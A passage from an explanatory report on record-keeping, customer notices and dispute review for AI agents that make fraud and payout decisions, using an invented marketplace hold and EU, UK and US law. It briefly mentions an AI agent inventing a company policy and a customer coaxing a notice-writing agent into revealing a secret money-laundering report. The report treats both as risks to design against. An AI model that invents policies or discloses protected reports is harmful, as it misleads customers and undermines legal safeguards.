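Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the European Commission had wanted the start of the duties to depend on technical standards being ready. The Council and the Parliament chose fixed dates instead, so the duties begin even if the standards are late. In September 2026, the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao had been unable to read either text, so it is unclear whether the standards will require logging anything as specific as a rule's version.

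### Whether fraud systems are high-risk

Point 5(b) of Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. This exception applies only to point 5(b), so a fraud detection system is still high-risk if it falls under another entry in the annex.

For example, point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. The European Commission's examples for this entry include a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud. The Commission classes it as high-risk, even though a case handler then takes over, because the flag can delay or suspend a payment. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* notes that there is no fraud exception for systems that assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Such a system stays high-risk even if it can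 also help detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is properly a separate system with its own purpose. Point 4(b) covers systems that decide whether to end work-related contracts, so it might apply to a delivery platform whose agent dismisses couriers for suspected fraud.

None of these entries seems to cover the marketplace's hold on a seller's payout, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 probably would not require the marketplace to log its holds, before or after December 2027. That could change if the marketplace also used the agent to decide which sellers are creditworthy enough for a loan. Annex III also has no entry for a private bank's money-laundering or sanctions checks.

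Firms that rely on this reading bear some legal risk. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems, published as a draft on 19 May 2026, will not be binding even when final, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

A firm not covered by the Act's logging duties still faces complaints, lawsuits and questions from other regulators. It has to decide for itself how long to keep its records.

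### How long to keep what

Six months can be too short for a dispute. If the marketplace deleted the record of 3 March on 3 September and the seller went to court in October, nobody could check whether her laptop was new. But a device list reveals when she works and which machines she uses, and a leak of many such lists would help the thieves F-12 is meant to stop. EU data protection law still applies under the AI Act, and it broadly allows firms to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose.

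The marketplace can reduce the conflict by giving the parts of a record different deletion dates. Suppose it lets sellers dispute a hold for twelve months. It might then choose these limits for the hold of 3 March:

| Part of the record | Who can open it | Delete on |
|---|---|---|
| Device keys, fingerprints and times of use | The reviewer of this seller's dispute | 3 March 2027 |
| Payout number, amount, rule, version and outcome | Reviewers and internal auditors | 3 March 2031 |
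| Checkpoint hash and entry count | Anyone | No date needed |

An open dispute would suspend the deletion of that seller's record.

Deleting the device list must not break the hash chain, so the marketplace should compute the hash of entry 1 from a hash of the list instead of the list itself. It can then erase the list and keep the list's hash, and the chain still verifies. *aiAuthZ* similarly clears the encrypted contents of old entries, marks the entries as redacted, and adds the redaction to the chain as a separate event. It never deletes an entry, so each decision and its outcome can still be proved.

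After the marketplace deletes the device list on 3 March 2027, a reviewer could still prove that the agent held the payout under F-12 version 7, but could no longer find out whether K-118 was new to the account, and so whether the hold complied with F-12. The deletion date the marketplace chooses for the device list therefore limits how long reviewers can check compliance with the rule.

The remaining hash can reveal the erased data if the data were easy to guess. Someone with a list of the marketplace's device keys could hash likely combinations until one matched. To prevent this, the marketplace can hash the data together with a long random number, then delete that number when it erases the data. The rest of the entry still contains a payout number that can be traced to the seller, so it needs a deletion date too. Once the marketplace deletes whole entries from the start of the chain, it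 has to start verifying from a later checkpoint.

Encryption can also limit what each reviewer sees. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event's contents and can disclose one event at a time, so an ombudsman could receive this seller's device list and check it against the chain without seeing anyone else's. The marketplace should also log who opens a record, because an employee who looks at a seller's record out of curiosity breaches the seller's privacy even if he changes nothing.

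Independent records create a privacy problem because they can double the personal data a firm has to protect. The outside log in the Hearsay experiment took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, partly because it kept repeated copies of rewritten files. For the comparison of holds, the payment ledger needs only the payout number, amount, time and requesting system. Zhao likewise advises limiting a second record to the fields the verdict requires.

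To use its record of the 3 March hold a year later, the marketplace will need the decryption key, the text of F-12 version 7 and the public key for checking the signatures. It should keep all three for at least as long as the record. It will also need the logs, which may be on the agent supplier's servers. The AI Act's retention duties cover only logs under a firm's own control, so the marketplace should make sure its contract lets it export the logs before it has a dispute or changes supplier.

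## Telling the affected person what was decided and why

The marketplace in the invented case may have a complete, unaltered record of its hold on 3 March, but the seller sees only the notice, which should tell her what the marketplace decided, why, and how to dispute it. Several laws set minimum contents for such notices. Most probably do not cover a fraud hold on a single payout, but the marketplace can still use them as models. Each requires facts that a firm can supply only if it recorded them when it made the decision.

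### The Dun & Bradstreet case

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that had to decide on enforcement said this information showed very good credit standing, so it could not explain the refusal. Another Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her a better explanation, but the company sent nothing more. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the explanation had to contain.

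The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this requires a firm to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

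The Vienna court's expert had proposed a long list of disclosures. It included the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had treated her consistently. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The 2019 ruling had found that "equal weighting" was too little information for CK to understand how her score came about. Similarly, the seller whose payout was held needs an explanation that is simpler than the program code of F-12 but more specific than "suspicious activity".

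The judgment also suggests that, for a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. For the held payout, replaying the decision with two new devices instead of three provides this information.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from disclosing more, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A firm that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The firm therefore needs a record of the exact rule it applied, even if the customer never sees it.

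This right to an explanation covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. No employee took part in the decision to hold the seller's money, but it is unclear whether delaying her €1,840 has a significant enough effect. That may depend on how long the hold lasts and how much she relies on the money.

She also has a broader right that applies whether or not a decision is automated. According to the judgment, people can ask a firm for the personal data it holds about them to check that the data are correct. The list of devices that used her account is very likely such data. But a firm normally has a month to answer a request, and her money would be stuck in the meantime, so the marketplace should put the list in the notice.

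### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a firm uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The firm must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies when an employee makes the final decision, so the record must show what the agent and the employee each contributed. The seller probably can't rely on Article 86, because payout holds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

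The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to her situation. Under Article 17, a marketplace that restricts a user because of illegal content or content that breaks its terms has to send a statement of reasons. Stopping payments and suspending an account both count as restrictions. The statement must include:

- the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts
- the facts the marketplace relied on
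- the law or contract term it applied, and why the content violates it
- whether it used automated means
- how the user can challenge the decision.

If the marketplace had stopped the seller's payouts because she listed counterfeit shoes, it would owe her all of this by the time the restriction took effect, so it could not reconstruct the reason later. The marketplace actually held her payouts because of logins to her account, not her listings, so Article 17 probably does not apply. The list is still a good template for a notice about a fraud hold.

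### Refused credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice that gives the reasons or tells her she can ask for them. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), quotes the standard that the reasons must be specific, indicate the principal reasons for the refusal, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet internal policies or that her score was too low.

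In effect, this standard requires the notice to give the actual reasons for the decision. Suppose an agent refuses a loan because the applicant has changed jobs often, but writes "high debt" in the notice. The notice would be wrong even if her debt was high. To write an accurate notice, the lender needs a record of the rules that decided the case or, if a score decided it, of the inputs that lowered the score.

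The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with adverse-action notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew this interpretation of the law on 12 May 2025, but the statute and Regulation B still require a lender that uses an AI agent to give specific and accurate reasons.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the state's 2024 AI Act with narrower rules on automated decisions in fields such as lending, insurance and employment. If an automated system materially influences a refusal, the firm has 30 days to send the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The consumer can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. Firms must keep records that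 show compliance for at least three years.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), that date depends on Colorado's attorney general completing the required rules in time. A legal challenge by xAI could also delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

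Colorado's law excludes fraud prevention, anti-money-laundering controls and sanctions compliance. Under this law, a customer will get a notice if an agent refuses her a loan because of her income, but she has no right to one if the agent holds her money on suspicion of fraud, even though the hold may do her more harm.

### Reasons for closing an account

Until 28 April 2026, Britain's payment services rules did not require firms to explain why they were ending a customer's contract. Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a firm that closes an account must now give at least 90 days' notice and reasons "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the closure. It must also explain how to complain to the firm and, if the customer is eligible, to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

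The new duties apply only to open-ended contracts that began on or after that date. For older contracts, the minimum notice period is still two months. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) notes that a firm and a larger business customer can agree to opt out. DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) points out that the rules also bind online payment processors and contain no exception for closures made to manage credit or reputational risk.

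The UK government's *Payment service contract termination rule changes*, a policy statement that preceded the regulations, says reason codes may be acceptable if they are specific enough. It discusses a notice that cites a breach of the firm's "Acceptable Use Policy" without identifying which part was breached. A firm can give a more specific reason only if its record identifies the clause and the supporting facts. The regulations do not help the seller, because a hold on one payout does not end her contract.

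US officials have recently put pressure on payment companies over their grounds for refusing service. On 26 March 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sent warning letters to the chief executives of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. In a law firm's alert, DiResta (2026) explains that denying people payment services because of their political or religious views may violate the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The alert, which Mondaq republished as *FTC Issues Debanking Warning Letters to Payment Industry*, also advises documenting every decision to terminate a customer.

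Suppose an agent closes a campaign group's account because too many donors disputed their card payments, and the group claims that the real reason was its politics. A record that gives only "reputational risk" as the reason would fit either explanation. A record of the rule, its version and the number of disputed payments would help the firm defend the decision, although a reviewer would still want to know whether the firm applied the same rule to other customers.

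### What the record has to supply

The laws apply to different events, but the information they require overlaps:

| Law | Event | Needed from the record |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Significant decision by software alone | Personal data used; the method actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a high-risk system | The system's part in the decision; the main grounds |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Restriction because of a user's content | Facts; law or contract term; use of automation; duration |
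| US credit law | Refusal of credit | The principal factors that the lender actually used |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Refusal in a covered field such as lending | System name, version and developer; types and sources of data |
| UK termination rules | Closure of an open-ended payment contract | Specific reasons; the date the contract began |

The invented marketplace's record of 3 March contains most of what a good notice needs, but it identifies the seller's devices by codes she can't interpret, such as K-118 and e05a. When the device service takes a fingerprint, the marketplace should also store a readable description, such as "laptop, Firefox on Windows".

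### When the law forbids an explanation

A bank that suspects money laundering has to report it to the authorities and often must not tell the customer about the report. In Britain, staff at regulated firms who reveal such a report commit an offence if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. US law forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it. A suspect who learned of the report could move the money or destroy evidence.

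The British termination rules allow this secrecy. A firm does not have to send a termination notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with a serious crime. The Treasury first proposed a stricter test of reasonable belief, but relaxed it after the industry objected that it would be too hard to meet. An innocent customer whom an agent wrongly suspects may therefore lose her account without being given reasons or the 90 days' notice. Her only remaining protection is the record, because a reviewer who hears her complaint has to judge whether the grounds for suspicion were reasonable. The reviewer can do so only if the record contains the facts behind the suspicion as well as the agent's conclusion.

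A vague notice can also reveal that a bank has reported a customer if the bank explains all its other closures in detail, because customers will soon learn what a missing explanation means. The bank can avoid this by using the same general wording for a wider group of cases, such as all closures that follow a money-laundering review. But some honest customers will then get less of an explanation than the law would have allowed.

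If an agent writes notices or answers customers, a persistent customer might also persuade it to mention the report. Instructing the agent not to mention it is a weak safeguard. Storing the report separately, where the agent cannot access it, is safer.

None of this justifies a vague notice to the seller. F-12 counted her devices, and nobody filed a report about her.

### Secret thresholds

Firms also argue that detailed reasons help fraudsters, and they are right about exact thresholds. If the marketplace disclosed that F-12 applies only above €1,000, a thief in control of the seller's account could split her €1,840 into two payouts of €920. If it disclosed that three new devices trigger the rule, he would use two. Colorado's law has a limited exception for this risk, which exempts firms from any disclosure that would compromise a fraud-prevention program they must run by law.

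But a notice without facts makes a dispute almost useless. The seller can only reply that she has done nothing wrong, which a thief would also say. The reviewer gets no new information and will probably confirm the hold. The Treasury supports the British rules partly because it expects customers to challenge closures more easily once they know the reasons.

Secrecy may also protect the threshold less than firms hope, because a gang with many stolen accounts can request payouts of different sizes and see which ones go through. An honest seller has one account and no reason to experiment, so she won't learn the threshold unless the firm tells her.

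The marketplace can tell the seller which facts led to the hold without disclosing the threshold. A list of three devices gives a thief little help, because he already knows which devices he used. He learns that three were enough for a hold, but not whether two would have been. Disclosing the €1,000 limit would help him more, because he could then easily get round it, and the seller does not need to know the limit to show that the laptop is hers.

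This compromise is in tension with the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, in which the judges suggested explaining what would have changed the result. Such an explanation ("with two new devices, we would have paid you") reveals the threshold. The marketplace could instead invite the seller to correct any device on the list, without telling her how many corrections it would take. If the GDPR right applies, the marketplace may have to defend that omission before an authority or a court.

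The marketplace can also disclose everything, including the text of F-12 version 7, only to a reviewer or a court. The seller has to trust someone else to check the rule for her. Few people would go to court over €1,840, so this protects her only if an internal reviewer or an ombudsman gets the same access. She also needs to know that the marketplace has withheld something. Colorado's law requires firms to tell the consumer when they withhold a trade secret or legally protected information, and the marketplace could do the same voluntarily.

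The case for secrecy weakens as the harm to the customer grows. The marketplace gains about as much from hiding a threshold on the sixtieth day of a hold as on the first, but by the sixtieth day the seller may be unable to pay her suppliers.

### Two notices for the held payout

The marketplace could have sent the seller this vague notice:

> Your payout is on hold under our payments policy because we have detected suspicious activity on your account. For security reasons, we cannot share further details. If you think this is a mistake, you can contact support.

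Everything in it may be true, and it would fit any hold the marketplace has ever placed. With the record of 3 March and readable device descriptions, the marketplace could have sent this instead:

> 1. On 3 March 2026 at 09:14 UTC, we put your payout P-7719 of €1,840 on hold. The money is still in your balance, and you can keep selling.
>
> 2. Software made this decision, number D-48213, without an employee checking it. It applied rule F-12, version 7, which holds some payouts after logins from several new devices.
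>
> 3. We counted three devices as new to your account in the previous 24 hours:
> A: phone, Chrome on Android, 2 March, 21:40 UTC
> B: tablet, Safari on iPadOS, 3 March, 06:15 UTC
> C: laptop, Firefox on Windows, 3 March, 08:52 UTC
>
> 4. We may count a device you already own as new if its browser or operating system has changed, for example after an update.
>
> 5. If you have used any of these devices before, please send us its letter and tell us what has changed. If any of them is not yours, please tell us immediately.
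>
> 6. We have withheld the exact limits in rule F-12 because thieves could use them. The employee who reviews your dispute can see them.
>
> 7. You can dispute this decision until 3 March 2027 by replying to this message.

The table compares the notices line by line:

| Line | In the vague notice | What the specific notice adds for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Your payout is on hold" | She knows which payout it is, and that she still has the money and can trade. |
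| 2 | "Our payments policy" | She knows that no employee has checked the decision, and can quote the rule and decision number. |
| 3 | "Suspicious activity" | She can compare the list with the devices she owns, and recognises the laptop. |
| 4 | Nothing | She can connect the laptop with her browser update. |
| 5 | "If you think this is a mistake" | She knows which fact to correct, or discovers that someone else has used her account. |
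| 6 | "We cannot share further details" | She knows what the marketplace has withheld, why, and who can see it. |
| 7 | "Contact support" | She knows how to dispute the hold and by when. |

Line 4 is the easiest to leave out and probably helps her most. Without it, she would recognise the laptop but might conclude that someone had secretly used it. Line 4 lets her reply that Device C is her old laptop and that she had just updated its browser, which the reviewer can check against the account history of K-118.

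The notice omits F-20 because that rule was not decisive for the hold. If F-31 had also applied, the notice would have to name both F-12 and F-31.

Software can fill in the first three lines from the record, so the agent can't invent a policy the way Cursor's did. The wording of line 4 depends on how the device service recognises devices, so the marketplace has to revise it when the service's software changes.

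A thief who controls the account could read the specific notice too, and claim that all three devices are his old ones. The marketplace should therefore send it to contact details that the seller confirmed before the first new device appeared. It should also use her reply to look for evidence rather than accept it as proof. A thief who first logged in on 2 March would have no account history like K-118's to cite.

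## Reviewing a disputed decision

On 10 April 2026, the seller in the invented case replies to the notice. She writes that device C is her old laptop, whose browser she had just updated, and that devices A and B are a phone and a tablet she bought that week. The marketplace's reviewer must then take eight steps: receive the dispute, preserve the records, reconstruct what the agent knew, replay the rule, test the disputed fact, decide again, reverse every effect, and answer the seller.

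Copying the records before changing anything protects the evidence. If an employee registered the laptop as a known device first, it would be hard to show later how the system had classified it on 3 March.

### From the complaint to the replay

When the reviewer receives the dispute, he restates the seller's message as a claim that evidence can settle, in this case that K-118 was not new to her account. He links the claim to decision D-48213 and checks that the reply came from the contact details used for the notice.

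The marketplace suspends deletion of all records in this case and, the same day, asks its suppliers for their logs, since they may not keep them for long. It copies the decision record, the login history of K-118, the ledger entries for the payout and the text of F-12 version 7. It also compares the hash chain with the checkpoint of 3 March.

The reviewer then reconstructs what information the agent had at 09:14 on 3 March. It had the amount, a count of three new devices, and their keys, but not the login history of K-118, which the marketplace held and the agent never requested. The fault in the device service matters for deciding what to repair, but the seller should get her money whether or not the agent was at fault.

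Replaying F-12 version 7 with €1,840 and three new devices gives a hold, as it did in March. Using the live system instead could mislead the reviewer. For example, if version 8, in force since 1 April, lowered the limit from three new devices to two, the live system would give a hold even with the correct device count.

### Why replay can fail for a language model

If a rule engine gives a different outcome on replay, the record is incomplete or something went wrong in March.

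If an agent had read F-12 as prose and decided for itself, a different outcome on replay would prove much less. Language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw. Even with the randomness switched off, tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers can change a word, and sometimes the verdict. If the agent holds payouts like this one in 60% of runs, a single replay could go either way, and neither result shows whether the hold was right. Even twenty holds in twenty replays would not be conclusive, because an agent that releases such payouts in 14% of runs would still produce that result about 5% of the time.

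The replayed agent may also make different tool calls. The reviewer has to give it the stored tool results, because the device service would now report on the wrong 24 hours. But the agent might request the history of K-118 this time, and no result is stored for that call because the agent did not make it in March.

The vendor may also have retired the model, and running the case on its successor shows only how the successor would decide. A firm can keep a copy of an open-weight model it runs, but it depends on the vendor for continued access to a rented one. For these agents, reviewers should treat replays as evidence of how stable the decision was, and apply the written policy to the facts themselves.

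### Testing the disputed fact

Replay cannot settle the seller's objection, because it reuses the count of new devices she disputes. The reviewer has to check the count of three against evidence that the device service did not produce. The login history of K-118 goes back to 2024, and its previous fingerprint differs from e05a only in the browser version, which fits her account of the update. The stored hardware details also match, so a thief has probably not copied the key. That leaves two new devices, too few to trigger F-12 version 7.

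Firms sometimes skip this step. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4391103* describes a case in which Mrs T, a customer of the British bank Monzo, disputed four early-morning transactions with a merchant registered overseas. Her account had also received two payments from a source she did not know. When she denied having fallen for a scam, Monzo concluded that she must have authorised the transactions and decided to close her account. The ombudsman thought the transactions had "all the hallmarks of fraud" and was concerned that Monzo had not looked more closely. The ombudsman also said it was not unusual for a financial institution to believe its technical evidence over a customer's testimony. Nothing suggests that an AI agent was involved, but an agent's tidy record could lead a reviewer to make the same mistake.

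### Four findings

If the hold turns out to be sound, the reviewer confirms it. Otherwise, he needs to record which of four things he found, because each calls for a different repair:

| Finding | Example from the marketplace | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The laptop counted as new | The data, and the software that produced them |
| Wrong rule applied | A hold under F-12 on a payout of €800 | The agent or engine that applied the rule |
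| Right rule applied, but unjust | Three devices that really are new, all bought by the seller for her staff | This outcome, and perhaps the rule |
| Undecidable | The device list is lost | The record-keeping |

Real disputes show a similar difference between getting a fact wrong and misapplying a rule. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that reviews social media platforms' decisions, disagreed with Instagram's ban on an account for counterfeiting. According to The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*, the account appeared to belong to a real shop in Italy selling authentic goods, so the ban rested on a wrong fact. In another case, TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) explains that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. Nobody disputed what the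 post contained, so the mistake was in how TikTok applied the rule.

The third finding is the hardest for a reviewer to make because every check of the record supports the firm. The seller with three new devices triggered F-12 as intended, but if she proves her identity by video call, holding her money no longer protects anyone. A reviewer who may only check whether the agent followed the rule has to leave the hold in place. Reviewers therefore need the power to make exceptions, and they should record the grounds for each one so that the next seller in the same position gets the same treatment.

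A separate label for undecidable cases lets a firm see how often its own records were inadequate to settle a dispute. The firm may be tempted to file these cases under "decision confirmed" because nobody proved the decision wrong, but that label would falsely imply that the review found the decision correct.

### Deciding afresh and reversing the effects

A reviewer who finds a mistake decides the case again using everything known on the day of the review, because the mistake alone does not settle what should happen now. For example, he might discover that the laptop was the seller's but that a thief had used the phone, and releasing the money would then be reckless. In this case, the seller has confirmed all three devices, and her bank details have not changed since August 2025, so the payout will go to the account she has always used. The stricter version 8 is no reason to withhold the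 money, because without the marketplace's mistake she would have received it before version 8 existed.

A fresh decision can also fall between the two sides' positions. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although its blurring complied with Meta's rules. Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the photo but showing it only to adults, and Meta did so in March 2026, three months after the photographer complained.

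The reviewer then looks for everything that followed from the hold. Suppose a nightly program had also sent the marketplace's payment processor a fraud marker, a warning that a thief might control the account. Other firms may act on a marker for years without knowing that the first firm has reversed its decision. In Britain, banks share such warnings through Cifas, a fraud-prevention body. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a firm that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone who received the data from it about the change, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The marketplace can do this only if it recorded who received the marker, preferably under the same decision number.

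| Effect | Action on 13 April | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on P-7719 | Release the payout | The ledger shows €1,840 paid |
| Fraud marker at the processor | Withdraw it | The processor confirms removal |
| K-118 treated as new | Link fingerprint e05a to K-118 | A test lookup returns a known device |
| Payout labelled as suspected theft in data for training fraud models | Change the label to legitimate | The corrected entry |
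| Flag under F-20 | Keep it for its own review | None needed |

The flag stays because it never depended on the devices. The marketplace also leaves the original decision record unchanged and adds the review as a new entry, since overwriting the mistake would destroy the proof that it happened.

The answer to the seller can be short:

> We have reversed decision D-48213. Device C is a laptop you have used since 2024, and our software wrongly counted it as new after a browser update. With the correct count, rule F-12 did not apply. We paid you €1,840 on 13 April and withdrew the warning we had sent to our payment processor. A separate flag remains because this payout was unusually large for your account. It does not stop payments, and an employee will review it by 20 April. If the delay cost you money, you can send us the details.

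This message implies that two new devices do not trigger F-12, a detail the marketplace had withheld from its notice. The risk is smaller now that the marketplace has confirmed her identity. It held her money for 41 days, although the evidence for releasing it was in its systems the whole time.

### Do people correct automated decisions?

A review helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the machine. Even experts often go along with it when they have the evidence in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested category, presented as an AI system's, and in the main set of 40 images the researchers had made 12 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion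 was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Unlike these radiologists, a fraud reviewer handling a dispute has the advantage of knowing that somebody objects to the decision, and often why. The experiment is therefore better evidence about routine approval of an agent's proposals than about disputes, though it gives no reason to expect a junior reviewer to notice a wrong device count unprompted.

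Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone (a small standardised difference of −0.23). The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks. Combinations gained when the people were better than the AI at the task and lost when the AI was better. This suggests giving the reviewer information the agent lacked, which at the marketplace means the history of K-118 and the seller's explanation. A reviewer who sees only the agent's inputs has little to add and may replace a good decision with a worse one.

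The timing of an AI's advice also affects how well people judge it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. They also liked these designs least, so a firm that chooses review software by staff preference may choose the wrong one.

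The marketplace could show its reviewer the facts, the rule and the seller's reply first, and reveal the agent's rationale only after he has written a provisional finding. This would reverse the order used in the money-mule system described earlier, where analysts read the model's narrative before forming a view. The marketplace could also slip in old cases with known errors and count how many errors the reviewer catches. He needs enough time and the authority to release money, and his bonus should not depend on how many holds he confirms.

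### When a second AI system may review the first

A second AI system can assemble the records, run the replay and point out a missing device history, at any hour and however long the logs are. But it may share the first system's mistakes. If it received the same count of three, it would confirm the seller's hold, however good its reasoning. It needs evidence from another source and, preferably, a different underlying model.

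Agreement between the two systems is also weak evidence unless the firm has tested the second one on cases with known answers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* found that no automatic evaluator did better than always answering "compliant". A reviewing system that always gave that answer would reject every dispute and still look accurate if most decisions were right.

The consequences of error suggest limiting what a second system can decide by itself. It can reverse a decision in the customer's favour if the amount is small and the evidence is clear, such as a matching device history. If it would reject the dispute, a person should decide. Fraudsters will probe the automatic route, so the marketplace would also have to cap the total it releases to one account through automatic reversals.

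### Legal rights to a review

Article 22 of the GDPR covers the same significant, fully automated decisions as the right to an explanation. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the firm relies on the contract or on consent, the person can have a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision. Guidelines endorsed by Europe's data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so an employee who just clicks "confirm" does not qualify. As with the right to an explanation, it is unclear whether the hold affects the seller enough for Article 22 to apply.

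Britain has loosened these limits. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which let firms make significant automated decisions on more legal grounds, with tighter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. The new articles cover decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". The firm must give the person information about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks. Britain therefore relies more on review after the decision, so the quality of the record matters more.

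The Digital Services Act offers users of online platforms two stages of review. Under Article 20, larger platforms must accept complaints for free for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Under Article 21, users can go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Hughes (2026) notes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that these bodies must be free or charge users only a nominal fee, and that platforms must engage with them in good faith but need not follow their decisions. Hughes heads Appeals Centre Europe, one of nine such bodies. The seller probably cannot use either article, for the same reason that Article 17 does not help her.

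US law sets firmer deadlines for errors in electronic payments. Under Regulation E, a consumer has 60 days to report an error, such as an unauthorised transfer, from the bank statement that shows it. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, but can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount within those ten business days. If it finds no error, it must explain why in writing and, if the customer asks, provide the documents it relied on. These rules protect consumer accounts, so they would not help a business whose payout a marketplace has held. The provisional credit is still worth copying, because it makes the firm bear the cost of a slow review instead of the customer. After ten business days, the marketplace could pay a held sum to a long-established bank account unless the reviewer has found specific evidence of theft.

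### How often reviewers reverse decisions

Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Where it could see the content in question, it disagreed with the platform 74% of the time. The Journal gives the breakdown from the full report:

| Basis of the decision | Number | Result |
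|---|---|---|
| The Centre saw the content | Nearly 5,000 | 74% against the platform |
| The platform did not supply the content | 10,000 | All for the user |
| The dispute fell outside Article 21 | 1,950 | All for the platform |

Adding the 10,000 defaults to the reversals would give a misleading user success rate of about 81% of all decisions, because in most of those decisions nobody had examined whether the platform was right.

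The 74% should also be read with care because it mixes complaints about too much enforcement with complaints about too little. It is up from 59% in the previous report, but the two reporting periods overlap by six months. In the previous period, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 63% of cases about posts they had left up, 52% of cases about posts they had removed, and 35% of cases about suspended accounts. Suspensions are the closest to the holds and closures discussed here, but the 35% is based on fewer than 150 cases. In the newest report, about 1,000 of the cases about content left up involved reported scams, and the Centre found that the content broke the platform's rules in 86% of them.

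Platforms reverse many of their own decisions before any outside body sees them. In the second half of 2025, Automattic, the owner of Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals under Article 20 and rejected 3,935. It changed its decision in 47% of appeals, excluding duplicates.

British banks lose less often when customers dispute refused fraud refunds. The Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts, overturned these shares of complaints closed in 2024, according to The Paypers:

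| Bank | Fraud and scam complaints | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Monzo | 3,372 | 34% |
| NatWest | 1,972 | 33% |
| HSBC | 2,535 | 32% |

Eastern Eye's *Monzo wrongly rejected over 1,000 fraud complaints last year, data suggests* uses the same numbers but describes them as cases referred to the ombudsman. They seem more likely to be closed cases. Monzo's customers brought 4,154 fraud complaints in 2024 (the sum of the two categories Cavaglieri gives in *Revolut still the worst UK firm for fraud complaints, warns Which?*), so 3,372 cannot be all of them. From January to August 2025, the ombudsman overturned the firm's decision in 32% of fraud complaints across all firms, and in 41% of those from Monzo customers who were tricked into sending money themselves.

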